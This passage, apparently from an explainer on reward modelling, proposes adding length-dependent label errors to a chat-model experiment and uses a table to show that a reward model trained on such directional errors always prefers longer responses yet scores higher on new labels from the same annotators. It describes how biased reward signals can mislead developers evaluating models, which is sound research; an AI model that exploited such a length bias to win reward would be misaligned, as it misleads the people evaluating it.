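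Li and colleagues included feature-dependent errors, but only in simulated control tasks. A small change to Gao and colleagues' experiment would allow researchers to compare these errors with random ones in chat models. They could add a bonus to each score for every extra word, instead of a random amount, and raise the bonus until the chosen share of labels was wrong.

They would have to be careful about the test labels. Suppose a flexible reward model learns the majority preference in each of the two datasets of 10,000 pairs. It picks the better response every time if the errors are random, but if they are directional, it always picks the longer response and is right on only 85% of pairs.

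| Test labels | Model trained with random errors | Model trained with directional errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 85% |
| New labels from the original annotators | 90% | 95% |

The biased model scores higher on new labels from the same annotators because it makes the same mistakes they do, so a developer who compared the two models this way would keep the worse one.
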